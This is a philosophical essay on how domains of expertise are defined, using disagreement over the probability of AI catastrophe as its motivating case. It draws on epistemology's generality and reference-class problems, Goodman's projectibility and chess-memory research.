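# How domains of expertise are individuated, and whether AI catastrophe is one

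## What it means to be an expert in a domain

An expert knows far more about some subject than most people do, or can do something far better, so others have reason to rely on them. People are experts in particular things, such as tax law, Roman history or the diseases of horses, and philosophers call each of these a "domain" or "field". Philosophers have argued at length over what makes someone an expert, but they seldom explain what a domain is, though most of their definitions use the word.

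It is usually obvious which kind of expert should answer a question. Everyone can see that a toothache is a matter for a dentist. For some questions, though, it is unclear. Suppose three people tell an audience how likely an AI catastrophe is, meaning an event caused by AI that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. A computer scientist who trains large AI models says 5 percent. A forecaster with a long record of giving accurate probabilities for elections and wars says 1 percent. A philosopher who has spent ten years studying arguments about machines smarter than people says 30 percent. A listener new to the subject asks which of the three is speaking within their expertise. Each of them is very good at something, but it is hard to say whether their expertise covers the question they have just answered.

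### Definitions of an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, separates people with unusual skills, such as violinists and billiards players, from cognitive experts, who have superior knowledge in a domain and can use it to answer new questions there. He admits the boundary is rough, because intellectual work takes skill too. The three speakers are offering judgments, so the relevant definitions are those of a cognitive expert.

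Goldman later proposed several, which Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, quotes from an article of 2018. One of them goes by what experts can do for other people. On this capacity definition, a person S is an expert in domain D if and only if S can help others, laypeople above all, to "solve a variety of problems in D" or to carry out tasks in D that they could not manage alone. S gives this help by imparting knowledge or skill. Two further definitions go by what experts believe, and philosophers call them truth-linked:

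- TL1: S is an expert in D if and only if S holds more true beliefs about D than most people, and fewer false ones.
- TL2: S is an expert in D if and only if S meets the condition in TL1 (high confidence in a truth counts as well as outright belief) and the absolute number of S's true beliefs about D is very substantial.

Croce finds the capacity definition both too loose and too strict. It is too loose because it would count a grandmother with a hazy idea of zoology as an expert if she can help her grandson understand how fish breathe. It is also too strict, since a chemist who makes discoveries but cannot explain them to anybody is still an expert in chemistry. Requiring experts to have fewer false beliefs is also a problem. Oncologists testing a new cancer drug will hold many views about it, some of them wrong. A herbalist who suspends judgment on all such drugs has no false views about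 them, but a patient would be foolish to ask the herbalist instead of the oncologists.

Nor is a large stock of true beliefs enough. Croce imagines a ski instructor, Denny, who memorises the answers to 10,000 exam questions in physiology so that he can feed them to his brother during the test. Grundmann, in *Experts*, has a similar character in Max, who knows no higher mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend and gets an instant answer to anything he asks. Max can come by as many mathematical truths as he likes. What he lacks, on Grundmann's diagnosis, is any ability to work an answer out from the evidence, and the same goes for Denny. Grundmann therefore builds evidence and reasoning into the definition. A person E is an expert in D at a time t if and only if:

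1. E has more evidence bearing on propositions in D than the majority has at t;
2. E reasons from that evidence better than the majority at t, in the sense that E's reasoning leads more dependably to true conclusions when it starts from true premises;
3. this evidence and this skill make E sufficiently competent about D.

Croce instead defines expertise by understanding, which requires grasping how the truths in a domain fit together. Grundmann thinks this is too demanding and cites the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who saw the correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. In *Experts*, Eder and Brössel doubt the example. G. H. Hardy, Ramanujan's host at Cambridge, described a man who seems to have understood his mathematics very well.

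That dispute makes little difference to the listener, because all of these definitions leave open how to choose the domain D. If D is "machine learning", the computer scientist easily satisfies Grundmann's three clauses. But if D is "whether AI will cause a catastrophe", the first clause requires her to have more evidence than most people on, among other things, how governments behave in an emergency, and she may have read no more about that than the listener has. The forecaster passes if D is "political events of the coming year", and the philosopher passes if D is "arguments about superintelligent machines".

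### Better than most people, and good enough

Goldman and Grundmann both set two conditions for expertise. The comparative condition is that an expert does better than most people, and the threshold condition is that an expert is also good in absolute terms, however badly everyone else does.

Taken literally, the comparative condition is easy to meet. Eder and Brössel point out that it could make experts of 49 percent of a population. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, notes that anyone who has taken a college chemistry class probably knows more chemistry than most people, and suggests that the threshold might have to be something like the 99.99th percentile. Whether someone meets the condition also depends on the comparison group. Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, describes a high-school student in Beijing who has learned to write more than 3,000 characters, which makes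 him an expert in Chinese calligraphy in Europe but an ordinary teenager at home. Miranda Vilchis sees no contradiction in this, provided that the comparison group is specified. A case that Eder and Brössel take from the philosopher Jamie Watson is harder to dismiss. If a disaster killed all the laypeople, most of the surviving experts would no longer be better than most people, although their knowledge would not have changed.

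Such cases suggest that being better informed than others is not enough to make someone an expert, and the threshold is meant to add what is missing. Goldman gives the example of Jones, who lives among people with many false beliefs about a domain and avoids a few of their errors. Jones is a little better informed than his neighbours but is not an expert. Grundmann adds that without a threshold, an "expert" might be wrong more often than right, and nobody has any reason to defer to such a person.

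Grundmann uses two examples to show how the conditions work together. Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who placed the earth at the centre of the universe, was an expert in his time. He would not be one if he arrived today, because even high-school students now know that the earth goes round the sun. He would eventually become one, though. Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, claimed to read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls. He surely knew more of phrenology's doctrines than anyone else alive, but he was never an expert in judging character, because no one can competently judge character from the shape of a skull.

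The contrast between Ptolemy and Gall is a good one, but it depends on which questions belong to each domain. Reliability is the share of correct answers within some class of questions, and that share can change as the class grows or shrinks. Ptolemy's tables gave the positions of the planets well enough for astronomers to keep using his methods for more than a thousand years. He clears a reasonable threshold of reliability on those questions but fails it on questions about which bodies orbit which. Gall was a capable anatomist of the brain, so the verdict that he was never an expert holds for his reading of skulls but not for all his work.

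Some philosophers would lower the threshold for expertise or remove it. David Coady holds that being much better informed than the people around one is enough. Croce tests Coady's view with the case of Emma, who belongs to a closed community under a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. Croce concedes that Emma is her community's medical expert if the point of experts is only to help laypeople. That seems right about whom her neighbours should ask, but it gives nobody a reason to trust her about a tumour. Watson would keep a threshold but let it change over time, because most of what Newton and Copernicus believed about astrophysics was false and a fixed threshold might exclude them. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, also counts Newton as an expert in the physics of his day, because he had enough evidence and enough skill to interpret it well. Ballantyne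 accepts that even a flawless expert may miss the truth when the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

Ballantyne's definition is awkward for someone who has to decide whom to believe, because the best-informed person alive on some question could meet it and still be a poor guide to the answer. The listener at the opening needs the stricter definition, on which an expert's evidence and skill in a domain are well above most people's and also good enough, in absolute terms, for others to rely on.

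### Reputation

The listener cannot directly observe what the three speakers know and will probably go by their titles. Goldman distinguishes objective experts from reputational experts, whom many people believe to be experts, whether or not they are. As Grundmann notes, reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, because some scientific geniuses go unrecognised and some people with a reputation for expertise are charlatans.

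Miranda Vilchis gives two real cases in which credentials were a poor guide to who was right. Alfred Wegener, who studied climate, argued early in the twentieth century that the continents had once formed a single mass and were still drifting apart. Geologists mocked him, partly because he was not a geologist, but measurements of ancient magnetism in rocks supported his theory some twenty years after his death. Andrew Wakefield had medical credentials and papers in leading journals, but his research linking vaccines to autism was fraudulent.

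Some social scientists define an expert as anyone whom a sufficiently large group of people takes to be one. Ordinary speech gives this definition some support. Quast (2018), in *Towards a Balanced Account of Expertise*, observes that people list on a CV the four years they worked "as an expert" for some organisation, meaning that they filled a role, not that their competence began and ended with the contract. But Quast argues that the role alone cannot make someone an expert, and imagines Kobe, a celebrated translator from Swahili who secretly passes all his work to freelancers. Kobe has a spotless reputation and delivers excellent translations, but he cannot translate. Eder and Brössel add that if having the reputation were all there was to being an expert, it would be self-contradictory to call a person with that reputation a fake.

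Reputations also tend to be broader than the competence behind them. Grundmann describes a dispute in Germany about nitrogen oxides, the gases in diesel exhaust. The German Society for Pneumology had reviewed 400 papers and concluded that the gases harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, published a reply that 113 other people co-signed. He argued that smokers inhale far higher concentrations and would all be dead within months if the studies were right. In January 2019 he and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, both professors, appeared on a television talk show. Köhler was quick and his argument appealed to common sense, while Wichmann talked awkwardly about numbers and studies, and the audience did not know what to think.

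Grundmann says that viewers should have trusted Wichmann, who had researched the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides and whose view most scientists in the field shared. Köhler had run a hospital and published a textbook on lung medicine, but he had never worked on nitrogen oxides. Grundmann's verdict looks right, but it depends on which domain we choose. Köhler counts as an expert if the domain is lung disease, but not if it is the effect of small doses of a gas on a large population.

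### Four accounts of a domain

A domain could be any of four things.

On the subject-matter account, a domain is a part of the world, or the body of propositions about that part. Someone who has read every book they could find on ancient Rome is, on this account, an expert in Roman history because of what their knowledge is about. Goldman's definitions fit this account most naturally, since they depend on how many true and false beliefs a person has in the domain's propositions.

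On the method account, a domain is the range of tasks for which one skill or method works. Stichter, in *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, describes expertise in a domain as "a collection of related skills". A piano tuner, for example, can tune an upright or a concert grand, whatever music people play on it, and her domain includes any instrument she can tune by ear with a tuning lever.

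On the community account, a domain is a social group whose practice one learns by joining it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have done the most to develop this account. Much of what the group's members know is tacit, meaning they act on it without being able to put all of it into words. For example, a new cook learns to tell when a sauce is ready, and what the chef means by "ready", by working beside the others for months.

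On the question account, a set of questions defines a domain, and the set may be very small. Ballantyne defines a field roughly this way, by its questions or topics. A commuter who has taken the same train for fifteen years may be an expert on whether the 8:15 will run late when it snows, but on nothing else about railways.

### The fields that bear on an AI catastrophe

Fileva wrote about experts in April 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown against Covid-19 on the advice of epidemiologists. She argued that whether a lockdown is a good idea all things considered depends on the spread of the virus, the economic costs, what isolation does to people who live alone, and how to weigh these against one another. Epidemiologists know about the virus, but anyone who takes their word on the whole question is relying on what Fileva calls "partial expertise".

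"Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is also a cross-cutting question, one whose answer needs evidence or skills from several established fields. Machine learning bears on what future systems will be able to do and whether training will give them the aims their makers intended. Computer security bears on whether such a system could break into other machines or escape the one meant to contain it. Economics bears on how fast companies would hand decisions over to AI, and political science on whether rival states would agree on limits. Biology is relevant because an engineered disease is one possible route to mass death. Ethics is needed to decide what would count as humanity losing control of its future. For example, it is unclear whether a world in which people gladly leave every important decision to machines would qualify.

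The probability a person gives for AI catastrophe therefore depends on how the catastrophe is defined. Someone who counts only human extinction can consistently give a much lower probability than someone who also counts a permanent loss of control, even if they agree about everything AI is likely to do. Studies that ask for these probabilities do not all use the same definition, so each figure has to be read with the definition its respondents saw.

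## Arbitrary collections of facts: domains drawn by subject matter

Suppose a man has memorised everything on page 47 of an encyclopedia. The page contains the end of an article on antelopes, a short one on antennas and the beginning of one on Antigua. He has more true beliefs about these subjects, taken together, than most people, and no more false ones. Under the simpler of Goldman's truth-linked definitions (TL1), he is therefore an expert in the domain "everything on page 47".

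If a domain is only a body of propositions, it is hard to say what has gone wrong. The problem remains when the person is a real expert, so it is not enough to object that the man himself is at fault because he cannot work out new answers, like Croce's ski instructor with his 10,000 memorised exam questions.

A tax adviser is tested on the domain "tax law and coin tosses". She answers 100 yes-or-no questions on tax law and gets 90 right, then predicts 100 tosses of a fair coin and gets 50 right. Her reliability over the whole domain is 0.70 (140 correct answers out of 200), but this figure is wrong for both kinds of question, because a client can expect her to be right nine times in ten about a deduction and half the time about a coin toss.

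The figure also depends on how many questions of each kind the test happens to contain. If a share *w* of the questions are about tax law, her reliability over the whole domain is

0.9*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*).

This comes to 0.88 with 190 tax questions and 10 tosses, and to 0.52 with 10 tax questions and 190 tosses, although she knows the same amount in both cases.

She can also meet both the usual conditions for expertise. Suppose most people get 60 of the tax questions right and, like her, 50 of the tosses. They score 0.55 on the whole domain, so she does better than most people. If the threshold is 0.65, she is also good enough in absolute terms, and so counts as an expert in tax law and coin tosses. Asking her for probabilities might not expose the problem. If she gave every answer a probability of 70 percent, 70 percent of her answers would be right, so her judgment would look excellent even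 though she was much too cautious about tax and much too confident about coins.

A domain like this is gerrymandered, like an electoral district with contrived boundaries. Its questions have so little to do with one another that success on some doesn't predict success on the others.

### The generality problem

Epistemologists have argued for about forty years over a similar difficulty for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Feldman pressed the difficulty in *Reliability and Justification* (1985), and Conee and Feldman set it out at length in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998).

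In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so it makes little sense to call them reliable. Only a type of process can be reliable, and those events belong to endlessly many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more reliable still. But because a window pane is solid, Smith is also judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally very unreliable. Reliabilists have to say which type counts, and this is the generality problem.

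Feldman identified two ways to choose a process type badly. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, explains them with the case of Jones, who learns from the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. The single-case problem, as Feldman calls it, arises when the type is so narrow that its only member is Jones coming to have this belief. Its reliability is then 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false, so even a lucky guess would come from a perfectly reliable process. The no-distinction problem arises when the type is too broad. "Reading", for example, covers novels and horoscopes as well as newspapers, so beliefs of very different merit come out equally justified.

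Domains can also be too narrow or too broad. If a domain contains only one yes-or-no question, everyone who answers correctly is perfectly reliable, including the people who guessed. In a domain as broad as "tax law and coin tosses", a single score covers both the adviser's good answers about tax law and her worthless ones about coin tosses.

Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to describe the process without implicitly judging the quality of the evidence. They compare a theory without such a solution to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, when the speaker decides which horses are suitable after seeing the results. The same mistake is easy to make with domains. The tax adviser is always right about "tax questions that she gets right", but no client can use that fact.

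Conee and Feldman doubt that either common sense or science can supply the right types. An ordinary zoo visitor can reliably identify a giraffe but may well mistake a crocodile for an alligator, although both are visual judgments of species. Scientific categories are no easier to choose between, because a single act of seeing is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

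Olsson is more hopeful. He argues that much of the dispute is empirical, because it depends on how often people agree in their assessments of reliability. He thinks work in cognitive psychology suggests that they often do, but that further experiments are needed. Such agreement would help explain why people recognise tax law as a domain but not the combination of tax law and coin tosses. But people can agree on a domain's boundaries even if nobody is reliable throughout it.

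Olsson also remarks in a footnote that, strictly speaking, it is enough to find a group of types that are all reliable or all unreliable, without identifying the one correct type. This helps a client choosing a tax adviser. If the adviser does well on tax law, on income tax and on the deductions that people like the client can claim, the client can rely on her without deciding which of these is her domain.

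Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification, not only reliabilism, needs a solution to the generality problem. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Either way, anyone who judges experts by their reliability faces a version of the problem, because someone has to choose which questions to score.

### The reference class problem

Suppose the adviser's next client asks about inheritance tax on a farm. Of her 100 earlier tax questions, 70 were about income tax and 30 about inheritance tax. She got 68 of the income tax questions right and 22 of the inheritance tax questions, including all five that involved farms. We would estimate the chance that her next answer is correct at 0.90 from all her tax answers, 0.73 from her inheritance tax answers, and 1.00 from her answers about inheritance tax on farms. The farm questions are the most like the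 new one, but there are only five of them.

This is an instance of the reference class problem. An event can be classified in many ways, and the probability we assign to it can change with the classification. People usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who identify probabilities with frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of it, including the subjectivist one, on which probabilities are degrees of belief.

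*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A firm with a thousand advisers and a million past answers could find out which ways of sorting questions predict errors, but a client with one unusual question still has to decide which past answers resemble it.

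### Subject matters as partitions

Perhaps the trouble is that "a body of propositions" is too loose a description of a subject matter. The philosopher David Lewis gave a more exact one in papers from 1988, including *Statements partly about observation*. He defined a subject matter as a partition of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A partition divides the worlds into cells so that each world falls into exactly one cell, and worlds in the same cell are alike as far as the subject matter goes.

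Plebani and Spolaore's *Subject Matter* (2021) illustrates this with the number of stars. One cell holds all the worlds with no stars, another all those with exactly one star, and so on. In Butterfield's summary of the definition, in *Some Aspects of Modality in Analytical Mechanics*, a proposition is wholly about a subject matter if the worlds where it is true make up one or more complete cells. "There are fewer than ten stars" is wholly about the number of stars, because it is true in every world in the ten cells from zero to nine and in no other world. "Some stars are blue" is not, because it is true in some of the worlds with a thousand stars and false in others.

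The same partition also represents the question "How many stars are there?" Each cell corresponds to one complete answer, and many linguists identify a question with the set of its complete answers. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* develops a theory in which any set of questions also yields a partition, where two worlds share a cell only if every question in the set has the same answer in both.

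This makes it easy to construct a subject matter. "Is this expense deductible?" and "Will the coin land heads?" have two answers each, so together they divide the worlds into four cells. If page 47 contains thirty independent facts, they divide the worlds into 2³⁰ cells, a little over a billion. Both are partitions, so both are subject matters by Lewis's definition.

The subject-matter account of domains and the question account are therefore equivalent, unless some partitions are privileged. Someone who thinks that tax law is a real part of the world and page 47 is not has to explain why the first partition is better than the second. Lewis's definition does not distinguish them, and it did not need to, because he wanted to know what makes a statement count as being about observation.

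Lewis's notion of subject matter also has trouble distinguishing experts in different areas of mathematics. Butterfield notes that it does not suit propositions that are necessarily true or necessarily false, and mathematical theorems are usually thought to be true in every possible world. If so, a question in number theory puts all possible worlds in a single cell, and so does a question in topology, which means the two fields have the same subject matter.

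### Which partitions are privileged?

Researchers outside philosophy have also found domains hard to define. In *Toward a topography of mind*, Hirschfeld and Gelman review work by psychologists and anthropologists on whether the mind has separate abilities for separate domains. They find no well-articulated account of what a domain is and remark that it is easier to give examples than a definition. Tennis (2003) makes a similar complaint about information science, where a "domain" might be an area of expertise, a body of literature or a group of people who share a working language.

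Wilkins (2011), in *Domains and theories in science*, doubts that the good domains match real divisions in nature that the sciences have found. Whether universities separate biology from chemistry makes no difference to nature, and biochemists work on both sides of the boundary. Not every domain can get its boundaries from a theory of that domain, because people must often have begun to study something before they had a theory of it. Wilkins gives the example of medieval herbalism, which began as a social construct and became a more natural domain as people corrected it through experience.

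In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked why some observations support predictions and others do not. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect other pieces to conduct it, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think the other men are too. To show how hard it is to state the difference, Goodman invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible because we can extend them from known cases to unknown ones.

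He also gave an example much like page 47: the claim that 8497 is a prime number, the far side of the moon is flat and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Tuesday. The first part is false, since 8497 is 29 × 293, but whether it is true gives us no reason to believe or doubt the other two. Likewise, a good answer about antelopes gives little reason to expect a good one about antennas.

Goodman thought that "green" is projectible because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions. "Tax law" meets that standard, since people have long relied on it to decide whom to ask. However, the standard excludes new fields, which have no such history, and admits phrenology, which people long used to judge character.

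Dudley Shapere, a philosopher of science, looked for the answer in how scientists come to investigate certain things together. In *Discovery, Rationality, and Progress in Science* (1974) he gives the example of electricity, magnetism, light and chemistry. In the nineteenth century scientists gathered reasons to think that these were related, so it made sense to look for a common account of them. A companion essay of the same year, *Scientific Theories and Their Domains*, lists what turns a body of information into a domain:

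1. Some relation connects the items.
2. The items, related in this way, pose a problem.
3. The problem is important.
4. Science is ready to deal with it.

Shapere later used "domain" more simply for the set of things that an inquiry studies.

The facts on page 47 are related, since an editor put them in alphabetical order, but the relation poses no problem that anyone needs to solve. Tax law and coin tosses have even less in common. Shapere's conditions therefore exclude both collections, and they explain why scientists group questions as they do. They are less useful for deciding whom to believe. In 1810 many educated people would have thought phrenology met all four conditions. Gall's followers supposed that skull shape was related to character, and that relation would have posed an important problem if it had existed.

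### A test for domains

Goodman's idea suggests a test: a domain is projectible if a person's record on some of its questions predicts their record on the rest. A domain can pass this test without being old, natural or important. A client who knows that the adviser got 45 of 50 tax questions right can expect her to get about 45 of the next 50 right, but her tax record doesn't help predict how many of 50 coin tosses she will call correctly.

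The result depends on how the examiner divides the questions. Suppose she randomly splits the adviser's 200 questions into two halves, each with 50 tax questions and 50 tosses. The adviser gets 70 right in each half. A weaker adviser, who knows the answers to only 60 percent of the tax questions, gets 55 right in each half. The score on one half predicts the score on the other very well, so the gerrymandered domain seems to pass, but only because both halves contain tax questions. If the examiner instead puts all the tax questions in one half and all the tosses in the other, she cannot predict the score on the second from a good score on the first. The most important division, then, is between the questions on which a person has a record and the question that someone now wants answered.

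A domain can pass this test even if it has no experts. Coin tosses, taken alone, are perfectly projectible because someone who has guessed half of them correctly will keep guessing half correctly. Reading character from skulls also passes, since people who have failed at it will keep failing. We use the test to determine how far a person's record extends, and the threshold for expertise to judge whether that record is good enough.

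Some natural domains fail this test, at least for some people. Hirschfeld and Gelman report research on children who know a great deal about dinosaurs. These children build up a rich network of causal knowledge, but it does not readily carry over to closely related subjects. So although "living things" is a natural category, a child's excellent answers about dinosaurs may be a poor guide to what the child knows about other animals.

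Whether a domain is projectible therefore depends on whom we test, and it would be misleading to call one projectible without saying for whom. Page 47 is projectible for the man who memorised it, because if he gets the antelopes right he will almost certainly get Antigua right, but it is not projectible for a zoologist. Testing only the best people can also mislead. If every adviser in a sample gets between 88 and 92 percent of the tax law questions right, the differences between them are mostly luck, and their scores on one half of the questions may not predict who does better on the other half. An examiner who looked only at the ranking might conclude that tax law is not a projectible domain, although everyone in the sample is reliable throughout it.

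The test also needs a track record, and often there is none. If no question of a certain kind has ever been settled, nobody can check whether success elsewhere carries over to questions of that kind. We can only judge how similar they are to questions that have been settled, which brings back Goodman's problem of deciding which similarities matter. Even a long record can become unreliable. If parliament rewrites the tax code, the adviser's 90 percent was measured under the old law, and her clients have to guess how much of her skill still applies.

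### Questions that cross fields

A question that draws on several fields need not be an arbitrary combination like tax law and coin tosses. In *Interfield Theories*, Darden and Maull (1977) studied theories that bridge two fields of science and found that such a theory may answer questions that arise in one field but cannot be answered within it alone.

The theory that chromosomes carry heredity is an example. By about 1900, plant and animal breeders had found that traits pass from parents to offspring in regular ratios. They wanted to know where in the cell the units of heredity were, but could not find out by crossing peas. Cytologists, who study cells under the microscope, had meanwhile seen that chromosomes come in pairs, separate, and reunite in new pairs. Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri noticed that chromosomes behaved as the units of heredity were supposed to, and concluded that chromosomes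 carried those units.

Here, the cytologists' observations changed what a breeder ought to believe. Cross-cutting questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized, need several kinds of evidence because each kind affects the answer. In a gerrymandered domain, one could remove half of the questions without changing the answers to the other half. The result of a coin toss, for example, has no bearing on what a tax adviser ought to believe about a deduction.

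Even if the parts of a question belong together, there may be no one who is good at answering it. A cytologist in 1900 might have been excellent on chromosomes but poor at judging how they bear on heredity. We have to find out case by case whether skill with the parts predicts success on the whole question. For AI catastrophe, as for other cases, what we can find out depends on what the available records cover.

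### Conjunctions from two domains

Sentences that combine domains raise a related puzzle about truth. Truth pluralists, among them Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch, hold that being true amounts to different things in different domains. They might say that a claim about a coin is true if it corresponds to the facts, and that a claim about tax law is true if it fits with statutes and court decisions. It is not obvious which domain a mixed compound such as "This expense is deductible and the coin landed heads" belongs to, or which kind of truth it has. Christine Tappolet objects that if the conjunction is true in some further way, its two halves must presumably be true in that way too, since they follow from it. But then one kind of truth covers everything, and the pluralist's separate kinds look unnecessary.

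Douglas Edwards replied in 2008 that a conjunction has its own kind of truth, which it has exactly when each conjunct is true in the way appropriate to that conjunct's domain. The conjunction doesn't have to belong to either conjunct's domain, even though its truth depends entirely on the truth of its conjuncts. The drawback is that this view adds a kind of truth for conjunctions, and presumably more for other compounds.

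Something similar works for experts, at least in simple cases. We don't need to find a field that contains both the deduction and the coin. The adviser is right about the deduction with probability 0.9 and about the coin with probability 0.5, and the two are independent, so she is right about both with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is well below the 0.70 she scored on the combined domain.

The multiplication fails when the probability of one conjunct depends on the other. Suppose an investor wants to know the probability that a new drug works and that the regulator will approve it. A pharmacologist gives the drug a 50 percent chance of working. A specialist in regulation thinks approval has a probability of 80 percent if the drug works and 10 percent if it does not. Using the pharmacologist's figure, she tells the investor that the overall chance of approval is 45 percent. The investor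 multiplies 0.5 by 0.45 and gets about 0.23, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Both experts gave sound answers within their own fields, but the investor had not asked for the probability of approval if the drug works, which the calculation required.

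## Chess positions: domains drawn by how far a skill reaches

A skill may have clearer limits than a subject matter. On the method account, a domain extends as far as a skill does, so we can look for its boundary by giving a skilled person stranger and stranger tasks until the skill stops helping. Psychologists have done this most thoroughly with chess. Serious players have Elo ratings, which organisers calculate from their results against other rated players, so researchers can rank them far more precisely than they can rank historians or surgeons. A strong club player is rated about 1800, a master about 2300 and a grandmaster usually 2500 or more.

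### Real positions and random ones

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters, unlike weaker players, could rebuild almost all of a position from memory after seeing it for a few seconds. But the masters did not consider more moves or look further ahead than the weaker players did.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and tried to reproduce it on an empty one. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his whole advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

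They proposed that masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A person can hold only about five items in mind for a short time. For a beginner each item is a single piece, but for a master it may be a castled king with the pawns in front of it, so five items can cover more than twenty pieces. Random boards contain few familiar groups. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions but remembered these hardly better than the other five (83 percent of the pieces against 79 percent), so he was not simply recalling games he had seen before.

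The 1973 experiment had only three players, and the master was not playing much chess at the time. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*. The strongest group recalled random boards better than the weakest in every experiment except the 1973 one. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions and about one more from random ones, so randomising the board removes roughly four-fifths of the advantage. Gobet and Simon think the rest remains because random boards contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a master knows more of these groups.

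The same thing happens outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments, including some in which programmers read shuffled lines of code and taxi drivers heard street names in random order. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because their results were weak.

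A random board is still a chess board, so someone who defines chess by its subject matter has no reason to leave it out. The experiments give us a reason, because most of the master's skill does not work there. They also suggest that a skill fades gradually instead of stopping at a line. Further from chess, it disappears. *No level up!* (Gobet, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which chess players' skill did not carry over to remembering shapes or to the Tower of London, a planning puzzle.

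### Inside and outside one opening

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested whether the skill also weakens within chess. Strong players specialise in certain openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game, and study the positions that arise from them. The researchers recruited players, from candidate masters to grandmasters, who specialised in one of two openings. The players had to memorise positions and find the best move in them. Some positions came from the player's own opening, some came from the other group's opening, and some were neutral, meaning they were hard to trace to any opening. Because each group's familiar positions were unfamiliar to the other group, the researchers could rule out that one set was easier.

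Gobet and colleagues report that all but one of the players did best on positions from their own opening. Outside it, they performed one standard deviation worse on average. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* compares this to a grandmaster playing only at master level.

Psychologists usually take a standard deviation in chess skill to be about 200 Elo points. A player whose rating is *d* points above her opponent's can expect to score

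1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With *d* = 200 this is 0.76. If two grandmasters have the same rating but only one of them knows the opening, and the handicap lasts all game, an even match becomes one that the specialist wins by about 76 points to 24.

A skill can therefore cover less than the domain we name when we call someone a chess expert. A rating may not show this, because players steer their games towards openings they know, so their results come mostly from positions that suit them. But a grandmaster who plays like a master outside her usual openings is still far better than almost everyone else, and is an expert in chess by any ordinary standard. A beginner can rely on her advice about any opening, but another grandmaster preparing for a championship match should ask a specialist in the opening concerned.

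### Is expertise brittle?

Kilov (2021) argues in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* that such narrowness is normal. He calls expertise brittle because experts often cannot transfer their skill to domains that seem very similar and often cope badly when something changes within their own domain.

His evidence for poor transfer comes from many activities. Air-traffic controllers, who track many aircraft at once, were no better than other people at tracking shapes and colours in a laboratory. Skilled players of the video game Tetris were unusually good at mentally rotating its blocks but not other shapes. Professional baseball players regularly hit balls travelling at more than 150 kilometres an hour, but they could not hit the throws of Jennie Finch, an Olympic softball champion, which travelled at about 110. A softball pitcher stands closer to the batter, so the players had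 about as much time to react as usual, a little over four-tenths of a second. They probably missed because they lacked practice in reading an underarm throw.

For changes within a domain, Kilov cites a study in which altering the rules of bridge hurt expert players more than novices. In another study, expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that had replaced a familiar rule on deductions. Chess players can also be misled by what they know. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Even experts who saw the familiar solution often missed the better one.

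Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Bridge experts have more skill to lose when the rules change, so a larger drop does not mean they ended up playing worse than the novices. The accountants are a better example because the novices overtook them. Kilov also mentions surgeons whose years of practice did not predict their scores on a keyhole surgery simulator. But he reports that scores on training simulators poorly predicted performance in the clinic, so the simulators may have been bad imitations of surgery. In the chess experiments on familiar solutions, the strongest players were the least likely to be misled.

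Kilov accepts that some skills are general. A person who can read philosophy can also read novels. But he suspects that skills become narrower as tasks become more demanding, so he questions the common view that philosophers have reasoning tools that work on any subject. If he is right, a philosopher's skill at finding gaps in arguments about free will is weak evidence that she can find them in arguments about AI, where she would also need to know a good deal about AI.

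### When principles transfer

The debate about transfer dates back to at least 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share components. Learning to add, for example, helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding.

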